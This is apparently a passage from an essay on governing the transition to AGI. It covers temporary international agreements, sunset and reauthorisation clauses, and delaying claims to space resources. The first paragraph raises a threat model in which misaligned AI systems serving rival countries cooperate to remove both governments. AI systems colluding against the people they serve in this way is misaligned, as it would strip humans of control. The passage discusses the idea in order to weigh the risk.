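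The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, points out that rival armies will probably depend on AI systems trained in similar ways. If both sides' systems were badly misaligned, they might cooperate to remove both governments, even if they had different goals, so dividing power among people would do little to divide it among AI systems.

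Governments could also make early agreements explicitly temporary. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first worldwide satellite network, began with interim agreements. They started to renegotiate after five years, and a final agreement took effect four years later. Countries other than the United States joined partly because they knew the first terms would not last. Forethought's draft treaty for a joint AGI project would require a permanent settlement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

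A lot could change in five years after AGI. If the project had become a world government by then, it could keep the interim terms and nobody could effectively object. MacAskill suggests that some agreements could expire after a set amount of computation rather than a set number of years, which would bring the deadline forward if AI sped up events. But then anyone with enough computers could also bring it forward. Even an honest renegotiation would happen after AGI had changed the countries' relative power, so waiting may help whoever is ahead.

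Reauthorisation clauses could apply this idea to the rights of AI systems or the powers of a world government. They work like sunset clauses in constitutions and, like them, can lapse by accident. Suppose the governments in Strong World Government agree to unite, but only for renewable terms of 20 years. If weaker enforcement leaves half the extinction risk in place, uniting has an existential impact of only +0.005, so the chance of permanence would have to fall below about 10% for the plan to be worthwhile. The clause would reduce it that far only if the people voting on renewal were free to refuse. It might be better to let the government's special powers expire but keep the ban on bioweapons in force, since one missed vote could otherwise allow an extinction, which would be irreversible.

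MacAskill also proposes delaying the division of space. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country that seized resources elsewhere in the solar system could outgrow all the others without fighting them. Countries could ban claims to these resources for now, or agree to a ban that begins once the space economy is 1% as large as the Earth's. New treaties could also require international agreement for any journey beyond the solar system, except for science. Few officials expect settlement soon, so such a clause might pass with little opposition.

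A short delay would lose very little of the value of a future that might last billions of years. The larger drawback is that everyone would stay near the Earth for longer, where one disaster could kill them all. Distant settlements would not necessarily protect people from a hostile AI that could follow them, however. Countries would also have to enforce the ban. If a few small spacecraft could claim a star system permanently, a single undetected launch might defeat the ban. An authority able to inspect every launch site would make this less likely, but would have some of the same powers as the strong world government. The major space powers could instead inspect one another's launches. None of them would then control the system, but the ban would depend on their continued cooperation.
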